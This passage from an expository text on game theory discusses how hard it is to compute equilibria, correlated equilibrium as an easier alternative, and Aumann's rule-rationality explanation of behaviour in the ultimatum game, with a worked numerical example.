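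This does not prove that a fast method is impossible. But if there is none, no process of learning or trading can quickly reach equilibrium in every game, because a computer could simulate that process and use it as a fast method. The computer scientist Kamal Jain remarked that if your laptop can't find the equilibrium, the market can't either. This is a serious problem for Nash's mass-action account as a general defence of equilibrium. Shapley's example showed only that one learning rule can cycle, but this argument covers every rule that a computer could simulate efficiently.

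This result describes the hardest cases, however, and many games are much easier. A computer can quickly solve two-player zero-sum games, and repeatedly deleting dominated strategies solves some others. In markets, finding equilibrium prices is PPAD-hard for some kinds of preferences but easy when a rise in the price of one good always increases demand for the others.

Computational complexity cannot explain most of the experimental results. A computer can solve matching pennies and the traveler's dilemma almost instantly, yet people still depart from equilibrium when they play them. Such complexity matters more for the large economies to which theorists apply equilibrium than for the small games in which psychologists and economists test it.

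Players may also settle on a correlated equilibrium, which is easier to find. In this kind of equilibrium, introduced by Aumann in 1974, each player receives a signal recommending an action, and nobody can gain by disobeying it. For example, the couple choosing between Bach and Stravinsky could toss a coin to decide which concert they both attend. Computers can find correlated equilibria quickly. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that play approaches the set of correlated equilibria over time if players tend to switch to actions they regret not having used before.

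### Rules that are right on the whole

Aumann distinguishes rules that do well on the whole from single acts that may be mistakes, which offers a way to keep optimisation without assuming that anyone calculates. Evolution and experience select the rules, so a person never has to decide how much to think about them and may follow them without knowing why they work.

Aumann applied this to the ultimatum game. In ordinary life people usually deal with each other again, and someone who accepts insulting offers will get more of them. Refusing such offers can therefore be a good rule, even though it loses money in an anonymous experiment.

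Suppose a person who refuses a $2 offer gets $5 more in later offers if others hear about the refusal, which happens in 95 per cent of her dealings. If she always refuses, she ends up $3 better off than if she had accepted in those dealings and $2 worse off in the rest, for an average gain of $2.75. Checking each time whether anyone would hear would save her $2 in one dealing in 20, or an average of 10 cents per dealing. If checking takes more than 10 cents' worth of effort, she does better to refuse every time.

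This works only if a refusal affects later offers and anonymous dealings are rare. Without evidence about how often each kind of situation occurs, a theorist can excuse any mistake by imagining a set of situations in which the same rule would do well. Evolution and learning favour rules that do better than the available alternatives, but these rules may still be far from the best possible, and a rule can persist after the conditions that made it useful have gone.

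Rule-rationality makes clearer predictions when researchers know what the usual situation is like. People should make most of their mistakes where an unusual problem looks like a familiar one, and fewer when the difference is easy to notice. The students in Caplin and colleagues' experiment may have made this kind of mistake. They held out for more money when the list of sums was longer, perhaps because they treated a longer list like a larger shop. Researchers could test this explanation by reminding students of the distribution of values before each list and checking whether the list's length still affected where they stopped.
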